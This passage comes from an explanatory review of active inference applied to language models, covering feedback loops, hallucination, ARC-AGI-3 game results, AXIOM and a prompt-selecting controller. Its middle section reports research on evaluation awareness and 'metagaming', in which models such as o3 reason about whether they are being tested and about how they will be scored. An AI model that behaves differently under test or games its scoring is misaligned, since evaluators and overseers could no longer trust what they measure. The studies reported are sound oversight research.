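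The feedback is delayed, and it is also unlabelled, because the next training corpus doesn't mark which text the previous model caused. In the earlier example of the two lamps, a person could learn which lamp drove the other only by knowing when somebody had pressed the switch by hand. A model trained on this corpus is like someone who only watches the lamps, even though its predecessor pressed some of the switches. Kulveit and colleagues partly allow for this. They require successive models to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another, and they call a loop tighter when the delay is shorter, when the next model keeps more of the old weights, and when interaction makes up more of the training data.

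A much faster loop also closes while the model is running. Filan pointed out that a language model adds each token it produces to its context and predicts the next one from the extended context. Alec Tschantz, an active inference researcher and one of the critics of expected free energy discussed earlier, made a similar point in a comment on the post, describing the context window as a surface on which both the model and its surroundings write. A model mostly writes its own observations there directly, which is unusual for an active inference agent, but when it asks the user a question, it acts on its environment to obtain an observation.

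Kulveit agreed that the loop closes at run time, but compared this to having only short-term memory, since nothing that happens in a conversation changes the weights. He also made what he called a very speculative guess that a system whose main training lacked the loop would struggle to acquire deep models of cause and effect later. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a network that had only imitated records later discovered new causal links by intervening, which counts against this guess, at least in very small worlds.

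### Prediction without a point of view

Kulveit and colleagues use the same mapping to explain why language models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Active inference theorists sometimes describe human perception as a constrained hallucination, in which the brain generates a guess about its surroundings and error signals from the senses keep correcting it. The senses also sample one place at one time, whereas a language model's training text comes from many. Kulveit and colleagues compare that text to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in other years. A threat to kill heretics, spoken with a drawn sword, might come from a history, a fantasy novel or a person playing a video game. To a system that learned only from such fragments, invented worlds would seem as real as current events.

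This explains why a model might continue a passage in the wrong register or treat fiction as fact. It does less to explain the common case in which the context is clear but the model gives a wrong answer, such as when it is asked for a little-known person's date of birth. The model lacks the fact, and a fixed point of view would not supply it.

Another problem is that a model's output becomes part of its input during generation, and nothing in the basic setup distinguishes the two. If a model invents an expert, the expert's name enters the context and the model treats it like any other evidence. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own movements as caused by someone else.

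Kulveit and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could put training documents in a more orderly sequence, so that the model learns in a more stable context, and they could distinguish the model's own text from the user's. Chat models already receive conversations in a template that marks who wrote each turn, which partly provides the second remedy. The template does not help much within a long answer, where the invented expert and the conclusions drawn from him belong to the same turn. If the first remedy works, a model should state fewer falsehoods after training on documents grouped by date and source than after training on the same documents shuffled. Kulveit and colleagues did not test this prediction.

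### Three routes to a faster loop

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the gap because customers want models that adapt quickly to new information and act independently. They described three ways this could happen, each with a tighter feedback loop than the one before.

On the slowest route, a model's outputs help to train the next generation, for example because people publish them and nobody filters them out of the training data. Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that this had already affected later models. The internet contained so much text about ChatGPT that chatbots from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT until their developers trained them not to.

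Developers also put model-written text into training on purpose. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, studied OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. For the safety prompts they examined, DeepSeek-R1 had written the answers that OLMo 3 learned to imitate. In the next stage, OLMo 3 learned to prefer one answer over another, and two Qwen3 models had written both. Model outputs therefore reach later models, but here DeepSeek-R1's habits passed to a different developer's model, while the argument requires a line of models that meets the effects of its own actions.

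On the second route, developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users. Use can also influence development more narrowly, through testing. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes turning misbehaviour it catches in deployed models into evaluations, then using these to improve later models. What a model did in the world then affects its successors, but people choose which behaviour to test, and the successor learns from the test rather than the original conversation.

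The third and tightest route is continuous online learning, in which a model's outputs and users' responses update its weights as they occur. Conventional releases can be far from this. OLMo 3.1 used the same training data as OLMo 3 and differed only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, so people's use of OLMo 3 added nothing to the training data for OLMo 3.1. The 2023 paper classes web search, in-context learning and reinforcement learning in training environments as only minimal versions of a closed loop, because nothing passes from deployment into later training.

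### Do tighter loops make models more self-aware?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that a model will become more self-aware as its feedback loop tightens. They imagine a person whose only view of the world is a feed from dozens of security cameras. This person could learn the layout of a building without knowing which figure on the screens was their own, and the quickest way to find out would be to wave a hand and watch the screens. Similarly, a system has no need to model itself as a cause of events until it acts and sees the results.

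Filan objected that the person could look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that there are other ways to locate oneself, such as knowing the colour of one's own coat, but thought them slower and less reliable. The prediction is then about how quickly and how well a model locates itself, and no longer implies that a passive learner cannot do so.

No standard measurement of self-awareness exists, but researchers have studied something close to it, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that this awareness rose during part of the training of OpenAI's model o3, which consisted of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be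 facing such a test went from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's 2026 post examines the same run.

This seems to fit the prediction, because reinforcement learning closes a loop inside training. But OpenAI's more specific explanation is that reasoning about how a task will be scored, or who may be checking, helps a model earn reward, so training makes it more common. This wider habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased on both alignment and capability tests. Explicit mentions of an alignment test stayed at zero on the capability tests.

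One comparison favours the explanation from reward. Signs of evaluation awareness increased greatly over training when OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when OpenAI said a low score would block it. A general growth in self-awareness should not depend on whether high or low scores block deployment. The model was not simply writing more either, since in one environment metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

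The model's reasoning was also a poor guide to where it was, worse than what a person could learn by waving at the cameras. It used ideas such as "training" and "evaluation" somewhat interchangeably. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of being in deployment.

With the OLMo models, researchers can follow the same behaviour through each stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave many versions of the 32-billion-parameter model the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning included the thought that this might be an evaluation. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning did. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the rate substantially, and training on preferences between answers then cut it sharply. Reinforcement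 learning raised it again, by about half on average from the start to the end of that stage.

Much of the rise during fine-tuning came from imitation. On 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the fine-tuning and preference data, 21% of DeepSeek-R1's answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected answers in the preference data. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the preference stage, which came next, lowered the rate because most of its preferred answers contained no such remarks. They could not examine the reinforcement learning stage in the same way because the developers did not release the answers the model wrote during it, and they caution that leading commercial models may behave differently.

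So a model can learn to talk about being tested just by copying another model that does. This passive training had a large effect without any feedback loop. The later rise during reinforcement learning is compatible with Kulveit's prediction, but we would expect it equally under OpenAI's explanation.

The distinction may even be present before fine-tuning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open models for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. They then checked whether this direction also separated real user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark.

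At the best layer of every model, it separated test prompts from user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. This is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen user request, so 0.5 is chance. Picking the best of many layers inflates the result, and some layers in the OLMo models did worse than chance. The OLMo models already showed the separation after pretraining alone. It became clearer with fine-tuning on example answers and changed little afterwards.

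A network trained on many exam questions and conversations could learn to tell them apart without any notion of itself. Much of what researchers call evaluation awareness could be learned the same way, so it is an imperfect test of a prediction about self-awareness. On this evidence, the statistics of text, imitation of other models and the pursuit of reward can together explain what researchers have measured. One could redescribe the reward as a preference distribution and call the result active inference, but this would add no new prediction.

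A better experiment would separate the effects of a model's own actions from the effects of extra data. Researchers could record one model's actions and their consequences, without any reward, and train both that model and a different one on the same records. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the model that produced the records should gain more self-knowledge than the other.

### A world that comes to match the predictions

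The other prediction is that language models will change the world to fit their expectations. Kulveit and colleagues think that once the feedback loop closes, a drive to modify the world could emerge from prediction error alone, without anyone trying to build an agent.

The post gives the example of a model that finds an unusually good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. When the next model trains on this material, any internal computation that produces the same explanation predicts the text well, so training strengthens it. Kulveit stresses that none of this requires the model to want anything.

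The example is plausible, but training does not distinguish a computation that caused the new text from one that only predicts it. To see what such a loop can do, suppose that writers use two words for the same thing equally often, while a language model chooses the first word 60% of the time. If the model writes a fifth of its successor's training corpus and the successor matches the word frequencies in that corpus, the successor will use the first word 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% of the time. With the same mix, the next model will use it 50.4% of the time. The preference fades because each model matches a corpus written mostly by people.

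The outcome changes if people copy the model. If their usage moves a tenth of the way towards the model's in each round, people and models converge at about 51.1%, so the quirk has a small permanent effect. The outcome changes much more if models exaggerate what they learn, as they do when they favour their most probable words. Suppose that models write 60% of the corpus and square the odds, so that a word they learned at 60% appears in 69% of their output. The word's share of the corpus then rises with each generation until it settles at about 72%, even if people never change their usage.

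In both cases the world's text becomes more like the model's, but this happens through copying and exaggeration, and no model benefits from having made the world easier to predict. The process is more like the spread of an accent than like an agent scoring policies and picking one. Kulveit summarises the dynamics similarly, saying that the feedback loops pull the model towards the world and the world towards the model.

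Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system without built-in preferences would by default try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals also have fixed priors, which are expectations that experience cannot revise, such as one about body temperature. These give their actions a useful direction. Kulveit agreed that pretraining supplies no real equivalent. Fine-tuning may supply one by fixing the model's predictions about what a helpful assistant would write. But he thought these preferences would be shallower than an animal's, because developers add them after the model has learned about the world, whereas an animal has its preferences from the beginning. Filan noted that people can strip safety fine-tuning from very large models for less than a hundred dollars.

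The OLMo data support the first step in this story, in which one model's habits enter another through training text. A test of the whole prediction would need to follow the effect into the world and back, showing that text written by people moves towards a model's predictions by more than ordinary changes in usage would explain, and that the movement grows as the loop tightens. To support the stronger claim of a drive, it would also have to rule out copying and exaggeration as the cause.

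### Output probabilities and beliefs about causes

In a mostly friendly comment on the post, Tschantz suggested a way to fill the empty row in the table above. Since a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, one could treat the sequences to which it assigns high probability as its preferences. For example, if a model is writing a history of human tools and something outside it keeps inserting words about bronze, the model would steer towards a passage on the Bronze Age, which fits both its own predictions and the inserted words.

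Tschantz also raised the most serious technical difficulty for the mapping, which is that a system can output probabilities without its internal states representing a probability distribution. Most active inference models do represent one internally, a belief Q(s) about hidden states, and variational free energy depends on it. A language model outputs a distribution over the next token, which is an observation. If nothing inside the model serves as Q(s), then saying that training minimises variational free energy is just another way of saying that it lowers surprise. Tschantz thought it was not obvious that language models have such beliefs, though he allowed that some arguments might support this reading.

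In the example of the machine with one fault, after one reading that points to the pump, the agent's belief that the pump is faulty is 90%, so it predicts an 82% chance that a second test will agree. If the second test agrees, its belief rises to 98.8% and its prediction for a third to 89%. A table listing every possible series of readings, with the frequency of each next reading, would give the same predictions without containing any belief about the pump.

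The two systems differ in how they handle different evidence for the same conclusion. The readings "pump, valve, pump" support the same belief as a single "pump", because the "valve" reading cancels out one of the "pump" readings. An agent with beliefs ends up in an equivalent state either way, and that state determines all its later predictions, including whether a repair will work. The table has a separate entry for each series, and nothing forces the entries to agree. If somebody tells the agent that the valve is brand new, it can revise one belief and all its predictions will change accordingly, while the table's entries would have to be rewritten one by one.

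Existing research on the internals of language models partly supports the claim that they hold beliefs about hidden states. In a well-known case, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could then read the position on the board from its activations, although the network had never seen the board. But the moves completely determine the position, so the result shows that a network can track a hidden state, not that it can hold a graded belief about an uncertain one.

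Heidari and colleagues' work comes closer to addressing uncertainty, since a prompt rarely makes it certain whether it is a test. They steered four models by adding the evaluation direction to the activations during generation. In three of them, this clearly raised the average score that a judge gave for signs of evaluation awareness, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth responded irregularly. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes. Without steering, though, the strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in size, and the two shared less than 0.04 nats of information, about as much as a random direction would give. A belief in the sense of active inference should regularly shape the system's own predictions, not just be readable from outside.

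The best way to settle Tschantz's objection would be to test language models on problems like the faulty machine, where the hidden cause is uncertain and Bayes' rule gives the correct belief exactly. Researchers could check whether some internal quantity equals 0.9 after "pump" and again after "pump, valve, pump". They could then set that quantity to 0.5 by editing the activations, and see whether the predicted reading, the predicted result of a repair and the model's stated opinion all shift by the amounts Bayes' rule requires. If they do, the model has beliefs of the kind active inference describes, at least for that problem. If each prediction has to be changed separately, the network is more like the table.

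## Language models that explore: the ARC-AGI-3 games

If language models lack the loop between acting and observing, as the missing-loop argument holds, they should do badly in an unfamiliar world whose rules they can learn only by trying things out. Researchers can test this prediction without settling what goes on inside a network. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games designed to put players in such a world. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026, when the best language models scored below 1%. Six months later, a language model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when it could keep a fuller memory of its own reasoning.

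### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn it takes one action and sees what changes, and nothing moves while it thinks. A game offers at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt to a language model says only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

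The player may not know which object on the screen it controls. The quickest way to find out is to make a move and watch, as it is for the person in front of the security monitors in Kulveit's example. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge from elsewhere helps as little as possible. The games rely only on very general ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The foundation published 25 games and kept two further sets of 55 games hidden. It made the hidden games harder and gave them different rules, so that practice on the public games would not help much.

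The score for a level compares the number of actions that the agent took, a, with the number that a typical successful person took, h:

level score = ( min(1.15, h / a) )²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. The foundation stops language models at five times the human action count, where finishing would earn only 4%. An agent that tries everything therefore scores close to zero, but thinking for a long time between actions doesn't lower the score.

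"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that every game has been finished by someone, not that a typical person finishes them all. Ten members of the public try each game once, without having seen it before, and the foundation accepts the game if at least two of them finish every level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in explaining its own low score, but its estimate fits the two-in-ten rule. The human action counts also come only from people who completed the level, so they leave out everyone who got stuck.

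### The scores

| Model | Games | What the model keeps between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, at release) | hidden | its visible replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, by July) | hidden | its visible replies | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July) | hidden | its visible replies | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | hidden | its visible replies | 62.7% |
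| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | hidden | its private reasoning as well | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | its visible replies | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | its private reasoning as well | 38.3% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. In July, Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September results.

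The two results for Astra differ because of the harness, the software that passes frames to the model and actions to the game and controls how much of the past the model can see. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The other harness lets a model use the memory features that its developer built. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses. The like-for-like figure is 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers the second kind of harness fair if its settings are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this benchmark.

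The early scores may not have measured exploration very well. A model receives each frame as text, with a value for each of 4,096 cells, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance. The foundation disagrees. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a specialised harness, which the foundation takes as proof that the model can read the frames. But that harness resembles the entry that won the first of two prizes for open-source solutions during the foundation's 2026 competition. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entry as a small language model that turns the game state into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. Such tools may help a model read the grid as well as reason about it, so the example doesn't settle the dispute. *DiG-bench* (2026) tries to separate the two abilities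 by imitating five of the public games in short strings of text, although some of the original puzzles are spatial and could not be copied exactly. Until a test separates them well, we can't rule out that part of the rise in scores comes from better reading of the grids.

### The loop within a game

Every model in the table had some kind of loop, in which it acted, saw the new frame and acted again. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this loop depends on memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it. With the same weights and the same public games, the score almost tripled, and the model wrote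 about a sixth as much text.

In active inference terms, the official harness nearly erased the agent's beliefs after every step. An ideal Bayesian agent could reconstruct them from the whole record, but GPT-5.6 Sol apparently could not do so reliably, and it used a great deal of text trying. Astra's results suggest the same thing more strongly. It scored 96.7% at its lowest reasoning setting when its private reasoning was carried over, compared with 62.7% at its highest setting on the standard harness.

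Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned. In one game it listed which cells to click for operations such as rotating a part. In another it tracked its own position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Like the B array of an active inference agent, the notes describe how each action changes the state, but they contain no probabilities. That may be enough in games without randomness. The agent in Seth Karten's *Continual Harness* comes closer to graded beliefs. It gives each remembered rule a confidence from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule repeatedly confirmed in play.

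In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols, and a third to check the predictions against what happened. People in the human tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat this as a comparison with them. Astra did, however, compare predictions with the results of its actions, the step that language models lack according to the missing-loop argument.

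### The loop during training

Many language models now also act during training. Developers run reinforcement learning in interactive environments, such as a browser or a game, where the model takes a series of actions and reads the result of each. Training makes successful series of actions more probable, including any steps that only gathered information.

This can teach exploration without rewarding curiosity. Suppose we train an agent on thousands of copies of the earlier machine, which has a fault in either its pump or its valve, and the agent can make only one repair. If it repairs a part at once, it succeeds half the time. If it first runs the test, which is right 90% of the time, and repairs the part the test indicates, it succeeds 90% of the time. Rewarding successful repairs will therefore teach the agent to test first, although the reward has no term for information gain. A network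 that sees its own history can at least learn to act as if it were curious when information is useful later, although Friston and his co-authors claimed that a system cannot learn to be curious.

This shows how such a habit could arise, but OpenAI has not made public how Astra learned to explore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, which would explain why they do badly when a harness removes that reasoning. Developers have otherwise published little about their training environments.

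ARC Prize is particularly worried that a developer could have a model repeatedly generate games that resemble the benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles, which show a few worked examples and involve no interaction. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning named the colours that the puzzles use for particular numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones partly to make this kind of training harder.

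With its private reasoning carried over, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. A player can save actions by choosing informative experiments or by starting with a good idea of what kinds of rule to expect, and the action count does not show which happened. If Astra did practise on similar games, some of its savings may have come from knowing what to expect.

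Neither loop changes the model's weights after release, so when Astra starts a new game with an empty context, it keeps what it worked out in the last game only if its notes were saved. Most deployed language models lack the continuous online learning that Kulveit and colleagues described.

### AXIOM, an active inference agent that learns games

An agent from the active inference tradition, described in *AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025), does learn in this way. It has no language model or neural network, and it updates its model of a game after every frame. Several of its developers, including Tschantz, work at VERSES AI, a company that develops active inference software and hosts the code for the agent and its test games.

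AXIOM's generative model has four parts, each a collection of simple probability distributions:

- One groups the pixels of a frame into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
- One sorts the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to another.
- One holds a list of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- One learns which motion and which reward follow, given where an object is, what is nearest to it and which action the agent takes.

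As the agent plays, AXIOM adds a new distribution whenever no existing one explains an observation well enough, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant ones. Merging lets it generalise. For instance, after losing points a few times when a ball hit particular places along the bottom of the screen, it can learn that a ball hitting anywhere along the bottom edge loses points. It simulates many possible action sequences and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which here combines the expected reward with the expected information gain about the fourth part of the model.

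Heins and colleagues wrote ten simple arcade-style games with help from a language model, and ran each agent for 10,000 steps in each game. They compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns the value of actions directly, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and plans with it. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
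|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had a higher average than BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, by a very wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied for the highest in two. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. The paper says AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game, but AXIOM is last in Cross and Drive in the paper's own table. The rivals improve with more practice, so the result is about learning quickly from little data.

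The last column is awkward for active inference because AXIOM had a higher average without the information gain term in eight of the ten games, although the difference was large compared with the variation between runs only in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues explain that the term drew the agent towards states that were informative but lowered its score. Much of AXIOM's advantage probably comes from the assumptions about objects and motion that its designers built in, and they name this hand-engineering as the main limitation. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn fast with such assumptions, but it gives little reason to think that expected free energy is responsible.

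AXIOM's games are also less demanding than ARC-AGI-3's. They give a reward during play, so the agent never has to work out the goal. The allowance of 10,000 steps is generous, although a step in an arcade game is a much smaller unit than a turn in ARC-AGI-3. If an ARC-AGI-3 player were allowed 10,000 actions and used them all on a level that people finish in 50, it would score 0.0025%. Active inference researchers still often test at this scale or below. *JAXbounce* (2026) presents a game like Pong as a step beyond low-dimensional environments. Its agent prefers to observe the ball being hit, and the score it uses to choose plans leaves out the epistemic term.

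### Has active inference been tried on ARC-AGI-3?

Nobody appears to have published results for a full active inference agent on these games. Wen proposes an agent that holds its beliefs in ordinary sentences and plans to test it on ARC puzzles. The closest attempt so far is *Explore Before You Solve* by Liew (2026), an independent researcher who says the active inference literature helped convince him that his agent needed a separate stage for updating beliefs.

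Liew's agent uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. At first the agent explores, and after each action the model writes a hypothesis about the game, what it is still uncertain about, and what to do next. Once the uncertainty is low enough, the agent tests its hypothesis with one to three actions and then carries out a plan. If something unexpected happens, it goes back to exploring. It is meant to explore by choosing the action with the highest expected information gain, but it measures uncertainty by the length of the text the model writes about what it doesn't know, which Liew calls a weak proxy.

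The agent solved 4 of the 25 public games, while a random player and a version that did not explore solved none. This is much weaker evidence for exploration than it seems, because the version without exploration could not have won. Its planning stage does not act without a hypothesis. A model three times the size also solved one of the games without exploring. In that same game, the small agent's first click set off a software error immediately before the game registered a win, and Liew has not confirmed why it won. He also reports that simple tricks beat all 25 public games, ten of them with a single blind action. But under the foundation's checks, 50,000 steps of random play were not supposed to beat any level, so he may have found faults in the software rather than ways of playing the games. For the foundation's competition, which does not allow calls to outside models, he replaced the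 language model with a search through possible sequences of actions, so that entry does not test whether the agent's way of exploring works.

### Which claims the scores bear on

The scores bear most directly on the causal claim, that a system cannot learn what causes what by observation alone. Language model agents intervene in these games, and the best of them works out the rules and the goal with fewer actions than most successful human players. As of 2026, then, language models can discover causes by acting, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

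These results don't rule out the narrower claim that a learner must have acted during training, because the models that did well had probably acted a great deal in training. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained only on records is better evidence against that claim, though its worlds were tiny. A direct test would compare a model that practises in games with an otherwise identical model that only reads the records of that practice.

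A defender can also keep the semantic claim that words mean nothing to a system without sensory and bodily contact with what they are about. Astra's note of its own position does seem to be about something, because it carries information about where the player is, which Astra got by moving and watching, and Astra uses it to plan. That goes some way towards meeting the conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for an internal state to represent something. But the note uses a label that Astra made up for a thing on a grid, so it doesn't show that the word "coconut" is connected to coconuts.

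The results also don't count against the motivational claim that nothing matters to a language model. The prompt told Astra to win, but losing had no consequences for it, whereas the human testers received five dollars for each game they finished. The results do limit what the claim can explain. Even if a sense that things matter adds something to understanding, an agent can apparently work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without it, and in fewer moves than most of the paid testers.

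## Active inference as a controller above language models

The models that played the ARC-AGI-3 games chose when to experiment and when to commit. Some researchers instead assign these decisions to a separate controller that uses the language model as a tool. This closes an action-perception loop around the language model, whose weights stay fixed.

Papers about such controllers use the term "free energy" loosely, in three ways. In some, the program has a generative model with explicit probabilities and computes free energy from it, as in the example of the faulty machine. In others, the designers approximate free energy with a score built from things that are easy to measure. If the score works well, that is evidence for the score but only weak evidence for the theory. In still others, free energy is an analogy, where the theory suggested a way of arranging prompts and nobody calculates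 anything.

### A controller that picks prompts and searches

*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) describes a controller that computes expected free energy from a full set of A, B, C and D arrays. It sits above a multi-LLM research agent that answers questions and can search the web. The controller models only which prompt or search is in use and the scores that tend to follow.

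| State factor | States | Observations that depend on it | Each A array | B array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 33 prompt combinations | accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness of the answer | 11 × 33 | 33 × 33 × 33 |
| Search | 11 search states | relevance and usefulness of the information, quality of the sources | 11 × 11 | 11 × 11 × 11 |
| Information | none, basic, detailed | the information state | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 |

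The agent receives seven kinds of observation, or modalities. Six are quality measures, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grades from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, giving 11 levels. The seventh is whether the agent has no, basic or detailed information.

The controller starts with uniform A arrays, which make every score equally likely under every prompt, and uniform D arrays, which make every state equally likely. Only its preferences are strong. For the quality measures, C assigns −16 to low scores and quadratically increasing values to higher ones. For the information state, it assigns −32 to "none", 8 to "basic" and 64 to "detailed". The program converts these values to log probabilities, so "detailed" beats "basic" by 56 nats. By comparison, a completely uncertain agent would gain only 7.0 nats from learning which of the 1,089 combinations of states it was in. When two actions lead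 to predictably different outcomes, preferences this large will outweigh any information the agent could gain about hidden states.

However, the largest preference, which is for detailed information, cannot affect the controller's choices. The B array for the information state has only one action, so the model predicts the same information state whatever the controller does, and the preference adds the same amount to every policy's score. The model also makes accuracy depend only on the prompt, so it cannot represent a good search leading to a better answer, which is the usual reason for searching.

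### One decision cycle

The controller repeats the following steps:

1. It takes in the latest observations and updates its beliefs about the three state factors.
2. It lists the policies, each two actions long. An action can be one of 33 prompts, one of 11 searches, or nothing, but never a prompt and a search together. That makes 45 options per step and at most 2,025 policies.
3. For each policy, it uses B to predict the states and A to predict the scores.
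4. It calculates each policy's expected free energy from the preferences, the expected information gain about hidden states, and the expected information gain about the model's own parameters.
5. It takes the first action of the best policy, with no randomness in the choice.
6. If the action is a search, the system searches the web and GPT-4o-mini grades the results. If it is a prompt, the research agent runs with that prompt and GPT-4o-mini grades the answer.
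7. It updates A and B, then starts again.

For step 7, the controller learns from running counts, the common scheme mentioned earlier. The rule for A is

new count = old count + η × ( o ⊗ Q(s) )

where o is a list with a 1 at the observed score and 0 elsewhere, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of o by every entry of the belief Q(s). Entries whose probability is zero stay at zero. Dividing each column of counts by its total gives the new A. For B, Prakki specifies the starting counts and the same learning rate, η, without writing out the formula. The usual rule adds a count to the transition from the state the agent believes it was in to the state it believes it is in now, under the action that it took.

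The learning rate is 50, so a single trial largely determines what the model predicts for a prompt. Each of the 11 score levels starts with a count of 1. Suppose the controller tries one prompt, is sure which prompt is in use, and observes an accuracy of 0.7. The count for 0.7 goes from 1 to 51, the column's total goes from 11 to 61, and the model now gives an 84% chance that the same prompt will score exactly 0.7 next time. With the ordinary rate of 1, it would give 17%. If the next score is 0.5, the model will give 0.7 and 0.5 a 46% chance each. The A array is therefore little more than a table of past scores.

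Prakki also uses the sign of G inconsistently, first defining G as a quantity that good policies make small, then giving the highest probability to the policies with the largest G. The later G is presumably the negative of the earlier one, although its formula also contains a term that rewards certainty about future states, which is different from expecting to learn something.

### What the experiment found

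In Prakki's figures, the learned A arrays start uniform and develop clear patterns that link different prompts and searches to different scores. The scores of the policies start nearly equal and spread apart. The controller mostly searches for roughly the first 40 steps and mostly tries prompts afterwards. Prakki reads this as a move from exploration to exploitation and says that the agent had learned an accurate model of its environment.

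The evidence that the model was accurate is weak. With a learning rate of 50, the arrays would stop looking uniform after one trial of each option, even if GPT-4o-mini had picked its scores at random. A test of accuracy would have to compare the model's predictions with scores it had not yet seen. The explanation for the switch from searching to prompting is also doubtful, because it relies on the rising information state, which cannot favour one policy over another in this model. The differences between policies had to come from the expected scores of particular prompts and searches, and from how much the controller still had to learn about them.

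Prakki did not compare the controller with a baseline, such as a fixed prompt, a random choice of prompts or another method of choosing. The only measure of the final answers' quality was the GPT-4o-mini grades that the controller was trying to raise. If GPT-4o-mini grades confident answers above correct ones, the controller will learn to choose prompts that produce confident answers. The paper also describes belief updating as having a thermodynamic cost, but the algorithm includes no such cost. The experiment shows only that one can connect a standard active inference agent to a language model through a handful of scores, and that it will run and settle into a pattern.

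### A therapist and a supervisor

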